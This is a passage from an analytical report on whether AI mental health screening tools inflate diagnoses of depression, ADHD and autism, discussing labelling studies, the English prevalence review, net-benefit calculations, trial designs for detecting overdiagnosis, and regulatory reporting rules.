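Experiments support at least one step of the hypothesis. *Inform and do no harm* reports that mental health awareness led some people to diagnose themselves falsely, and that teaching them about the nocebo effect, in which people who expect symptoms notice or develop them, made this less common. This is encouraging because an app could include such a lesson next to its results at almost no cost. But false self-diagnosis in an experiment is several steps away from a diagnosis in a medical record, and the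 paper also acknowledges that awareness is associated with less stigma and more help-seeking.

Clinicians might also broaden their idea of depression when they see few real cases. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people had to pick out blue dots, threatening faces or unethical research proposals. As the real examples became rarer, people expanded their idea of what counted. A doctor reviewing patients flagged by a very sensitive tool would also see few real cases. In the general practice described earlier, about 9% of the patients flagged by the voice tool would have depression, compared with perhaps half or more of those referred by a colleague. After seeing a few dozen healthy people in a row, the doctor may begin to find depression in the least happy of them. Unlike people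 judging dots, doctors have written criteria, so this is only a possibility, but it could be tested cheaply with case descriptions.

### What a label does to the person who gets it

Some of the harm from an unnecessary diagnosis may come from the label itself. *Public awareness of mental illness* cites research in which young adults who had labelled themselves depressed felt less able to control their condition, and coped with it less well, than equally depressed people who had not. However, they chose the label themselves, and feeling less in control might have led them to do so.

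Experiments with sham tests avoid that problem because the researchers decide who gets which result. In *Effects of a chemical imbalance causal explanation on individuals' perceptions of their depressive symptoms*, Kemp, Lickel and Deacon (2014) took cheek swabs from students who had been depressed. They told some that the test had found a chemical imbalance behind their depression, and the others that it had not. The first group became more pessimistic about recovery, had less confidence that they could improve a bad mood themselves, and thought drugs more credible than therapy. They did not blame themselves any less, although people usually expect a biological explanation to reduce self-blame. Companies that sell a "voice biomarker" of depression are in effect offering a similar explanation.

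Another sham test is more worrying for screening because its result changed how people remembered their symptoms. Lebowitz and Ahn (2017), in *Testing positive for a genetic predisposition to depression magnifies retrospective memory for depressive symptoms*, had people use a saliva kit and then told them, at random, that they did or did not have a genetic predisposition to depression. Those told they had it reported more symptoms over the previous two weeks, even though those weeks had been no worse for them, on average, than for the others.

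A flag from a phone could distort the follow-up interview in the same way. A man who slept badly on four nights out of fourteen might normally tell his GP that he sleeps all right, but after an alert he might say that he has trouble sleeping. A few answers like that can raise someone's symptom count from three to five. A service can reduce the risk by asking about symptoms before it reveals the result, but this isn't possible when an app has already sent the alert straight to the user.

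Feedback did not noticeably increase diagnoses among the false positives in the DISCOVER trial. However, most of those participants already suspected they were depressed, whereas the students and the saliva testers learned something they could not have known.

Diagnostic labels also do a lot of good. The final report of the *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* says that for many people a diagnosis is clinically necessary and personally meaningful, and can explain difficulties that have damaged their lives. An adult who has thought of herself as lazy for thirty years may feel relieved to learn that she has ADHD. People with broad concepts of mental illness attach less stigma to it and are more willing to seek help. *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health* notes that public knowledge has generally grown in recent decades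 while stigma towards some conditions has fallen. Greater awareness of diagnoses may have contributed to the fall in stigma.

Hits Radio reports the review's finding that people in England need a diagnosis to get help in schools and in parts of the welfare system. If overdiagnosis means a diagnosis that does no good on balance, then whether someone is overdiagnosed can depend on how support is given out. For example, a boy with mild ADHD might cope well if he had a quiet room for exams. If his school gives quiet rooms only to pupils with a diagnosis, the diagnosis helps him. If the school gives one to any pupil who needs it, the same diagnosis may bring him nothing but a label. He is overdiagnosed only in the second school, although his symptoms are the same in both. The review wants England to move towards the second arrangement, which it calls "needs-led plus diagnosis", with support before,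 during and after an assessment.

### Missed illness and the English review

The review's findings differ sharply between conditions. For anxiety and depression, surveys of the general population show a real increase. The share of adults aged 16 to 64 in England with a common mental disorder rose from 15.5% in 1993 to 22.6% in 2024. The survey included people whether or not they had seen a doctor, so looser diagnosis in clinics cannot explain the rise. *More Treatment, but Not Less Anxiety and Mood Disorders* similarly describes inflation as likely in general medical settings but much less likely in surveys where trained interviewers ask structured questions.

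Such surveys still depend on what people are willing to report. *Effect of community members' willingness to disclose a mental disorder* discusses why common mental disorders have not become rarer in several rich countries that provide far more treatment than they used to. One possible answer is that treatment works, but people have become readier to report symptoms, which hides the improvement. If so, this readiness may also explain some of England's extra seven percentage points. The review's interim report suggests it is not the whole explanation, because difficulty with everyday functioning has also increased among people with high levels of distress. If the extra people mostly had mild symptoms that they had come to describe in stronger terms, the average difficulty in that group should have fallen.

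The best surveys suggest that the prevalence of ADHD and autism has been broadly stable, while diagnoses have risen sharply. In English general practice, new autism diagnoses rose from 12 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 80 in 2017. More than 560,000 people had an open ADHD referral at the end of 2025, over 17 times as many as in 2019.

Part of the rise in diagnoses is overdue recognition. Between 2000 and 2018, the rate of new autism diagnoses rose from 20 to 111 per 100,000 among males and from 4 to 40 among females. The ratio of males to females diagnosed fell from five to one to under three to one. Unless autism suddenly became more common in girls, doctors had been missing many girls who had it. The interim report also suggests that services still miss people with ADHD in some groups, particularly adults and people in the criminal justice system. NHS England's *Report of the independent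 ADHD Taskforce*, which looked at how to get people support in time, favours digitising assessment and moving it into neighbourhood health centres. These changes would give screening software a much larger role.

There are also signs that the threshold for diagnosis may be falling. By October 2026 recorded cases seemed to exceed the number expected in some younger age groups, according to Patient Safety Learning's *ADHD and autism at risk of over-diagnosis, says government review* (2026). The share of children who start medication after an ADHD diagnosis has roughly halved since the pandemic. This could be because the new cases are milder, or because of the serious shortage of ADHD medicines that began in Britain in 2023.

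An excess of diagnoses over the expected number is only as reliable as the estimate behind that number. The final report estimates that 3.8% of children aged 5 to 15 have ADHD, while the interim report quotes a figure of about 5% for children and young people. An area where 4.5% of children had a diagnosis would have too many by the first estimate and too few by the second. Even if the number of diagnoses matched the number of children with ADHD, some diagnoses could be wrong and some cases missed. For example, if 5% of children have ADHD and 5% have a diagnosis, but one diagnosis in five is wrong, then 1% of all children are wrongly diagnosed and another 1% have undiagnosed ADHD. The review stresses that underdiagnosis, misdiagnosis and overdiagnosis can happen at once.

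Commentators have nevertheless read the review as support for one side or the other. NSUN's *Putting ‘overdiagnosis’ to bed* (2026), by a network of people who have used mental health services, says the review found that "there is no widespread overdiagnosis of mental ill-health". The review only declined to conclude that overdiagnosis was happening at scale, and *GPs should do more ADHD care amid overdiagnosis concerns* (Pickover, Fox and Canter, 2026) reports its warning that the balance of risks may be changing. NSUN has good reason to be wary, since it says politicians used claims of overdiagnosis to justify cutting disability benefits, but a finding that distress is real and rising does not show that every diagnosis is right.

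*Independent review into prevalence and support for mental health conditions* (Fonagy, Baird and Wessely, 2026) describes two young people whom a screening tool would have to tell apart. One is a student who is very lonely but not depressed, and whose doctor prescribes antidepressants when more company would do more good. The other is the review's chair, Peter Fonagy, who writes in the foreword that he arrived in England alone at fifteen with almost no English, and within a year had stopped wanting to eat or leave his room. A neighbour noticed and sent him to a clinic, where therapy saved his life. To a phone that measures movement and calls, the two might look almost identical. A tool sensitive enough to find the young Fonagy will probably also flag the student, and the outcome then depends on whether the next person to talk to the student offers a prescription or a way to meet people.

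### How much of the trend could be due to AI

None of these studies can show that AI caused any of the rise in diagnoses, and much of the rise came too early for AI to have caused it. Young adults began to report more distress than older people in the early 2010s, and the steep rise in autism diagnoses was well under way by 2017. ChatGPT was not released until the end of 2022. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media are older and may have spread ideas about ADHD and autism, but they recommend videos rather than screen viewers for disorders.

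Timing is less helpful for explaining the most recent increases. ADHD diagnoses accelerated after 2020, and the rate of new cases among women aged 20 to 24 more than doubled compared with the earlier trend. The acceleration began before chatbots were popular, though they could have added to it since. The after-effects of the pandemic, wider public awareness and the growth of private clinics, which now carry out more than half of NHS-funded ADHD assessments, could also have contributed. Because all of these changed in the same country over the same few years, their effects cannot be separated using national totals.

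*Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports a British Psychological Society survey of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, who had seen a 49% rise over twelve months in the number of patients using AI for support. Of those surveyed, 87% worried about inaccurate information. The survey covers only what therapists noticed and feared among people who had already reached a therapist. It does not show how many people came to believe they had a disorder because of AI, how many of them were wrong, or how many later got a diagnosis.

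England's waiting lists for ADHD assessment could also hide any effect of chatbots on diagnoses for years. Suppose a region's clinics can assess 1,000 people a month and diagnose 700 of them. If chatbots doubled the number of people asking for an assessment, the clinics would still assess 1,000 a month. The waiting list would grow, but diagnoses would stay at 700 a month, or fall if the newcomers were less likely to have ADHD.

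## Measures for oversight beyond accuracy

National totals cannot show how much a screening tool adds to a rise in diagnoses. A clinic that uses one can find out more, because it can follow what happens to each person after the tool flags them. The table lists eight measures a clinic could track.

| Measure | Data needed | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | The tool's own logs | A threshold that is too low, or an update that has shifted the scores |
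| PPV at local prevalence | Interviews with a random sample of flagged patients | Too many false positives among the clinic's own patients |
| Calibration | Predicted risks and interview results | Risk estimates that are too high or too low |
| Assessments per confirmed case | Appointment records and interview results | Follow-ups that use up scarce appointments |
| Conversion from flag to diagnosis and treatment | Flags linked to diagnoses and prescriptions | Clinicians who accept false positives or ignore good flags |
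| Severity at diagnosis over time | Symptom and functioning scores for each new patient | A drift towards milder cases |
| Diagnoses later withdrawn | Revised diagnoses, with reasons | Misdiagnosis |
| Outcomes of flagged people left untreated | Follow-up of people who had no treatment | Flags for problems that would have passed anyway |

### From the flag to the patient's record

The share of patients flagged is the easiest measure to collect, and it limits how high the PPV can be. If 5% of patients are depressed and a tool flags 28% of all patients, at most 5 of every 28 flagged patients, or 18%, can be depressed. A sudden jump in the share flagged may also mean that an update has shifted the tool's scores.

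Measuring the PPV itself requires interviews by people who do not know which patients the tool flagged. The clinic's diagnoses are a poor substitute because its doctors have seen the flags. If interviewers find depression in 14 of 100 randomly chosen flagged patients, the true PPV could be from about 9% to 22%. If they find it in 56 of 400, the range narrows to about 11% to 18%.

The same interviews can test calibration. If a tool gives 200 people a risk of about 10%, about 20 of them should be ill. If only eight are, the tool overestimates risk, perhaps because its developer rebalanced the training data and did not correct for it. The AUC would not reveal this. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) notes that dividing all of a cancer model's estimates by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, even though women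 with obvious cancers would then appear to be at low risk.

If every flagged person gets an assessment, the number of assessments per confirmed case is 1 divided by the PPV. In the example of 1,000 people, this is about 7 at 80% sensitivity and 12 at 95%. These averages obscure the higher number of assessments needed for the extra cases found by raising sensitivity from 80% to 95%, which is about 39 per case.

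Conversion is the measure closest to diagnostic inflation. It is the share of flagged people who receive a new diagnosis, or start treatment, within a set time such as six months. It is most useful when compared with the PPV. Suppose a tool flags 282 people, of whom 40 are depressed. If clinicians diagnose 70 of them with depression, at least 30 of those diagnoses are wrong. If they diagnose only 10, at least 30 depressed people do not receive a new diagnosis. A clinic should count treatment separately from diagnosis, because a doctor can record "low mood" and still prescribe an antidepressant.

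Severity at diagnosis is harder to interpret. Suppose a district used to diagnose 100 people a year, 40 of them severely depressed, and now diagnoses 160, again with 40 severe cases. The severe share has fallen from 40% to 25%. The 60 extra patients may be getting useful help with milder depression, or they may have been about to recover anyway. Without severity scores, nobody would notice that the severe share had fallen. Moynihan and colleagues observe that evaluations of tests usually cover whether a disease is present, but not whether it has reached a stage that matters to the patient. Clinicians should record severity scores before they see the tool's flag.

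Few diagnoses may be withdrawn even when many are wrong, because misdiagnosed patients can seem to have recovered and busy doctors have little reason to delete old codes. A service would learn more by reviewing a random sample of diagnoses after a year and recording patients who recovered separately from those who never met the criteria.

The outcomes of untreated people need similarly careful interpretation. People who decline treatment may be less ill than those who accept it, or too ill to come to an appointment, so their recovery rate does not show what would have happened to everyone else without treatment.

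### Net benefit

A clinic could have all these figures and still not know whether to use the tool. Net benefit combines the good and the harm in one number. It starts from p, the risk at which referral becomes just worthwhile. By the cost formula, each false positive then cancels out p ÷ (1 − p) of a true positive. Subtracting the false positives at that rate from the true positives, and dividing by n, the number of people screened, gives:

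Net benefit = TP ÷ n − (FP ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares calculating net benefit to working out the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, which requires an exchange rate.

Suppose a clinic sets p at 10% for referring people with possible depression, so that one case found is worth nine false alarms. In the 1,000-person example:

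80% sensitivity: 40 ÷ 1,000 − (242 ÷ 1,000) × (1 ÷ 9) = 0.013

95% sensitivity: 47.5 ÷ 1,000 − (530 ÷ 1,000) × (1 ÷ 9) = −0.011

A net benefit of 0.013 is as good as finding 13 depressed people per 1,000 with no false alarms. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of 0, so the negative figure means the clinic would do better to switch the tool off than to run it at 95% sensitivity. The next table gives the results for other values of p, as cases per 1,000 people.

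| p | False alarms that cancel out one case found | 80% sensitivity | 95% sensitivity | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 35 | 37 | 31 |
| 5% | 19 | 27 | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 13 | −11 | −56 |
| 15% | 5.7 | −3 | −46 | −118 |

The 95% setting beats the 80% setting only when p is below about 2.5%, that is, when a missed case is judged worse than about 38 false alarms. At p = 10%, the best choice is to flag everyone whose risk is at least 10%. This finds only 30 of the 50 depressed people but has a net benefit of 0.019, higher than either setting. Van Calster and colleagues criticise fixed targets because a demand for 90% sensitivity can imply very different views of false alarms, depending on the tool's specificity and the prevalence. They also object to choosing the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Like rebalanced training data, that rule makes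 the weight of a missed case depend on how rare the illness is.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that net benefit is positive exactly when the PPV is higher than p, which gives a quick check of its sign. The PPV is 14% at 80% sensitivity and 8% at 95%, so with p at 10% the tool passes at 80% sensitivity and fails at 95%. On the assumptions used earlier, Kintsugi's voice tool would also narrowly fail, because only about 9% of the general practice patients it flagged would be depressed. The check can also reveal poor calibration. If a tool is meant to flag people with a risk of 10% or more, and fewer than 10% of those flagged are ill, it is overestimating their risk, unless the result is due to chance.

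Net benefit can also support a sensitive tool. If everyone flagged at the 95% setting fills in the short questionnaire from the earlier example, the clinic can refer only those who are positive on both, 40 ill people and 80 healthy ones. The net benefit at p = 10% then rises from −0.011 to 0.031. Vickers and colleagues would subtract the burden of the questionnaires as "test harm". If the clinic would give a perfect questionnaire to up to 200 people to find one case, each questionnaire counts as a loss of 1/200 of a case. The 577 questionnaires then subtract about three cases per 1,000 people, which leaves a net benefit of 0.028.

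### Disagreement about the exchange rate

The obvious weakness of net benefit is that somebody has to choose the threshold, p. Hoessly warns that the result is arbitrary unless p reflects the real harms and benefits of a particular action. A phone call from a nurse might be worthwhile at a risk of 3%, whereas a prescription would need a much higher risk. The threshold also depends on how effective the action is. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of its users an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth taking only at a heart attack risk of 10% or more. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

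Experts disagree about the risk threshold for acting. Van Calster and colleagues report that when researchers asked clinicians from several countries at what risk of cancer they would choose more extensive surgery for an ovarian tumour, the reasonable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. A decision curve plots net benefit across the whole range, so people who set the threshold at 5% and people who set it at 10% can agree that the depression tool should run at 80% sensitivity rather than 95%, while someone who sets it at 15% would use neither setting.

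Researchers already use decision curves for mental health and addiction. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reproduces one for a model that predicts which patients will not recover from a first episode of psychosis. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* compares tools for detecting opioid misuse at values of p from 5% to 50%. At 50%, missing someone who misuses opioids counts as no worse than wrongly flagging someone who does not. Few doctors would accept that weighting if a flag led only to a brief follow-up conversation.

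Statisticians also disagree about how to handle uncertainty. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should generally pick the option with the highest expected benefit even if the difference is not statistically significant, as a commuter would take the bus that has been faster on average. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty. Hoessly's advice seems better for psychiatric tools, because many of the studies are very small and a clinic can usually wait for a larger one before buying a tool.

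### Studies that could detect inflation

Net benefit measures how useful the tool's flags are, but inflation depends on what clinicians do after a flag. Even complete clinic records have no comparison group, so any rise in diagnoses might have happened without the tool. Researchers could address this by randomly choosing which clinics switch the tool on and counting diagnoses and prescriptions in all of them.

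They would still need interviews. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients are depressed, and diagnoses rise from 30 to 50 in the clinics with the tool. The rise could have two very different explanations:

| Per 1,000 patients | Clinics without the tool | With the tool: missed cases found | With the tool: looser diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded diagnoses | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| – criteria met at interview | 25 | 43 | 28 |
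| – criteria not met | 5 | 7 | 22 |
| Depressed but undiagnosed | 25 | 7 | 22 |

The records would look the same in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, interviewers would have to assess a random sample of patients, flagged and unflagged, against the same written criteria. The interviews should take place within days of the screening, because patients who have since recovered no longer meet the criteria for a current episode. Interviewers' judgements can also become looser over the years. Having them rate a few old recorded interviews again, mixed in with new ones, would show whether their ratings have changed.

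The sample of unflagged people has to be large. Suppose the tool flags 282 of 1,000 people, and researchers interview 100 of the flagged and 100 of the other 718. If 14 of the flagged people interviewed are depressed, they represent about 39 of the 282. But each depressed person in the unflagged sample represents about seven people, so the tool's estimated sensitivity is 85% if the interviewers find one and 73% if they find two. Researchers can make the estimate more precise by interviewing more of the people who scored just below the threshold, where most of the missed cases are likely to be, and adjusting the weights to match.

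Another option is to score every patient and randomise whether the clinic uses the 80% or the 95% setting to flag them. Researchers would then compare diagnoses among patients whose scores fall between the two thresholds. With 10,000 patients in each group, about 2,950 in each would fall in this range, of whom 75 would be depressed. If clinicians diagnosed 250 of them in the low-threshold group and 50 in the other, at most 75 of the 200 extra diagnoses could be correct, so the lower threshold would have caused at least 125 more wrong diagnoses. Leaving a suicidal person unflagged for the experiment would be unethical, so researchers would have to exclude anyone who showed signs of danger and follow them up at once.

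Randomising thresholds within a clinic is efficient, but it could miss inflation that occurs because doctors' idea of depression gradually widens. A doctor who gets used to milder cases would probably diagnose more loosely in both groups, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Randomising whole clinics avoids this problem but requires many more patients, because clinics already differ so much.

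Neither design shows overdiagnosis until researchers look at people's later health. *A novel methodological framework was described for detecting and quantifying overdiagnosis* (2022) sets out how to do this for conditions other than cancer. It focuses on the "additional diagnoses", the people whom one diagnostic strategy counts as ill and another does not. Researchers ask whether these people do worse than others if untreated, and whether treatment helps them. If neither is true, the diagnosis has not helped them. The paper calls evidence about these outcomes a "Fair Umpire", because researchers can use it to judge between two strategies without assuming that either is right.

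The Lown Institute's *What exactly do we mean by overdiagnosis?* reports a similar recommendation for cancer, to use randomised trials with long follow-up and little or no screening in the comparison group. Keeping screening that low may be the hardest condition to meet in psychiatry, because patients at a clinic without the tool can still download an app or tell a chatbot how they have been feeling. Researchers would at least have to ask them whether they had done so.

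### Using the course of an illness

Trials are slow, and some researchers hope to find overdiagnosis in data that hospitals already hold. Capurro, Coghlan and Pires (2022), in *How data can help prevent overdiagnosis*, propose following large numbers of patients through their records to see how a disease usually develops, then looking for groups who meet the disease's definition but come to little or no harm. Doctors could use the results to improve the definition, and The Hospitalist quotes Capurro's suggestion that developers train digital screening tools on the disease's usual course as well as its definition.

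Capurro and colleagues tried this on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They trained a model on hundreds of thousands of American hospital admissions to predict who would develop sepsis within hours. Among the patients whom the model flagged and who later met the official criteria, almost 5% had trajectories that looked the same as those of patients who never developed sepsis. They conclude that the definition of sepsis needs more work.

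Another possible explanation is that the treatment worked. A patient who gets antibiotics within the hour may follow much the same course as one who was never in danger. The same problem would arise with depression, where a good recovery might mean either that the diagnosis was unnecessary or that therapy succeeded. Records of flagged people who had no treatment would avoid this problem, although such people are not typical.

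Psychiatric records also contain less data than hospital records. Ward staff measure blood pressure and temperature many times a day, while a GP's notes on a depressed patient might list only four appointments and a prescription. If the patient then stops coming, the notes don't show whether he got better or gave up on treatment. Phone data could provide the missing information, but only if the service monitored people closely after screening.

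*Algorithm can identify people who have been mis- or overdiagnosed*, from sciencenews.dk, describes University of Copenhagen research that uses records to map the illnesses people typically have before a particular diagnosis. Someone who reaches the diagnosis by an unusual route may have been wrongly diagnosed or overdiagnosed. This could help a service choose which cases to review, but it would be risky to treat an unusual route as proof of a wrong diagnosis. If a woman is diagnosed with autism at 40 after years of treatment for anxiety, her route looks unusual mainly because doctors used to miss autism in women.

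### When the label is a risk

Overdiagnosis needs a different definition for tools that predict a future illness instead of detecting a present one. Theriault, Reynolds and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the measurement of overdiagnosis in the context of disease precursors*, knew of no earlier attempt to define or estimate it for risk assessments. In their example of screening for fracture risk, a woman counts as overdiagnosed if screening correctly labels her as high-risk but, without screening, she would never have known about the risk or had a fracture.

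The Canadian task force applied this idea in its guideline, *Recommendations on screening for primary prevention of fragility fractures* (Thériault, Limburg and colleagues, 2023). It estimated that 11.8% of screened women aged 65 and over would be overdiagnosed if the tool predicts hip fractures, and 19.3% if it predicts a wider group of major fractures. Over ten years, screening would prevent about 12 fractures per 1,000 women. The task force rated the overdiagnosis figures as low-certainty evidence and still recommended screening for this group, because it judged that the benefit outweighed the harm.

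High figures are unavoidable under this definition. If a perfectly calibrated tool tells 100 women that they each have a 20% risk of a fracture, about 80 of them will never have one. The share is higher for rarer events. About 95% of the veterans whom REACH VET flagged each month in 2018 had no recorded suicide attempt or death that month, although being called may have kept some of them safe. *Screening to prevent fragility fractures among adults 40 years and older* offers a narrower definition that counts only people who decide to start treatment after discussing their risk and would never have had a fracture. That suits psychiatry better, because the label "at risk of depression" does little harm if it leads only to a conversation, but more if it leads to years of medication.

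### What regulators and journals ask for

Regulators mostly look for failures other than overdiagnosis. American rules require device makers to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, and British rules that took effect in June 2025 require them to monitor their products and report serious incidents. Neither set of rules would usually require a report when a healthy person takes an antidepressant for a year.

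The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering what else to ask for. In September 2025 it invited comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Its advisers also discussed digital mental health devices that year, as MedTech Dive reports. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the paper is not even draft guidance, but a list of 26 questions on subjects that include monitoring after sale. By early November the agency had received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

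Under the paper's proposals, as summarised by the law firm Katten, requirements would depend on how much a device matters to a patient's care and how independently it acts. Developers would put the device through a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on a doctor's training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Psychiatric benchmarks would need to include many healthy people, unlike the textbook cases on which researchers have tested language models. Manufacturers might also have to monitor an underlying model supplied by another company, which would help to catch updates that change the share of people flagged. But the proposals might not cover a voice tool that only calculates a score, because it is not generative AI.

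The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats AI software as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification. Developers must state its accuracy, make human oversight possible and monitor it once it is in use. Two provisions are directly relevant to diagnostic inflation. The people who oversee a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, and developers of systems that keep learning must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later ones. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

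None of these rules specifically requires anyone to report how many flags become diagnoses. Apps sold for general wellbeing may also fall outside most of them.

Reporting guidelines for researchers come closer to the measures described here. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated the guidance for studies of prediction models, and Hoessly counts it among the guidelines that recommend, or at least mention, net benefit. For studies of diagnostic accuracy, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) added 18 new or modified items to a 2015 checklist, following consultation with more than 240 people. The items cover matters such as the data, the evaluation of the tool, and bias. According to *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*,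 researchers should also state the tool's intended use and how it fits into a clinic's workflow. That would make it harder to test a tool on people who are mostly depressed and then present it as suitable for everyone.

These guidelines govern how researchers report studies, and a full and honest paper can still describe a bad tool. They do not cover what a clinic does two years later. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* adds that the STARD-AI checklist is long, may date quickly and will make a difference only if researchers, journals and regulators adopt it. A regulator could make some of the checklist's items compulsory and also require reporting of the share flagged and the conversion rate, which a health service could calculate from its existing records.

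### Cost, privacy and missed illness

The interviews are the main expense. If each takes an hour, 400 of them would occupy a full-time clinician for about 11 weeks, in services that already have long queues. It seems fair to ask the company that sells the tool to pay, but money will not help if no clinicians are free. Clinics could share the work by each interviewing a few patients and pooling the results. This would make the overall result more precise, but it could hide a clinic where the tool works badly.

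Following people from a flag to a diagnosis also requires linking an app's data to medical records. Someone who never asked for help could then have a mental health flag in a research database, and a pupil might fear that her parents will see it. A health service can reduce this risk by linking the data itself and giving the company only totals. Asking for consent protects people better, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and the people most harmed by a false alarm may be among the least willing to take part.

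It may take years to learn which diagnoses were unnecessary, and by then the developer will have replaced the model, as happened with REACH VET. In the meantime, services can check the share of people flagged every week and conversion every few months, and pause a tool if either changes sharply. A sharp change would not prove overdiagnosis, but it would be a good reason to start interviewing.

The most serious objection is that closer scrutiny of false alarms will leave more ill people without help. Several of the measures improve if a tool flags fewer people. In the 1,000-person example, the setting that weights both errors equally looks good because it needs only one and a half assessments per confirmed case, but it misses 44 of the 50 depressed people. Net benefit is harder to inflate by flagging fewer people. At p = 10%, that setting's net benefit is less than half that of the setting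 with 80% sensitivity.

Even net benefit depends on knowing who is ill, and clinic records show only the cases that somebody noticed. A service that interviewed only flagged patients would learn a lot about false alarms but nothing about the people its tool missed. Interviews with unflagged patients are therefore worth their cost, particularly among groups that doctors have tended to overlook. If these interviews reveal many depressed people just below the threshold, the service may have good reason to lower it.
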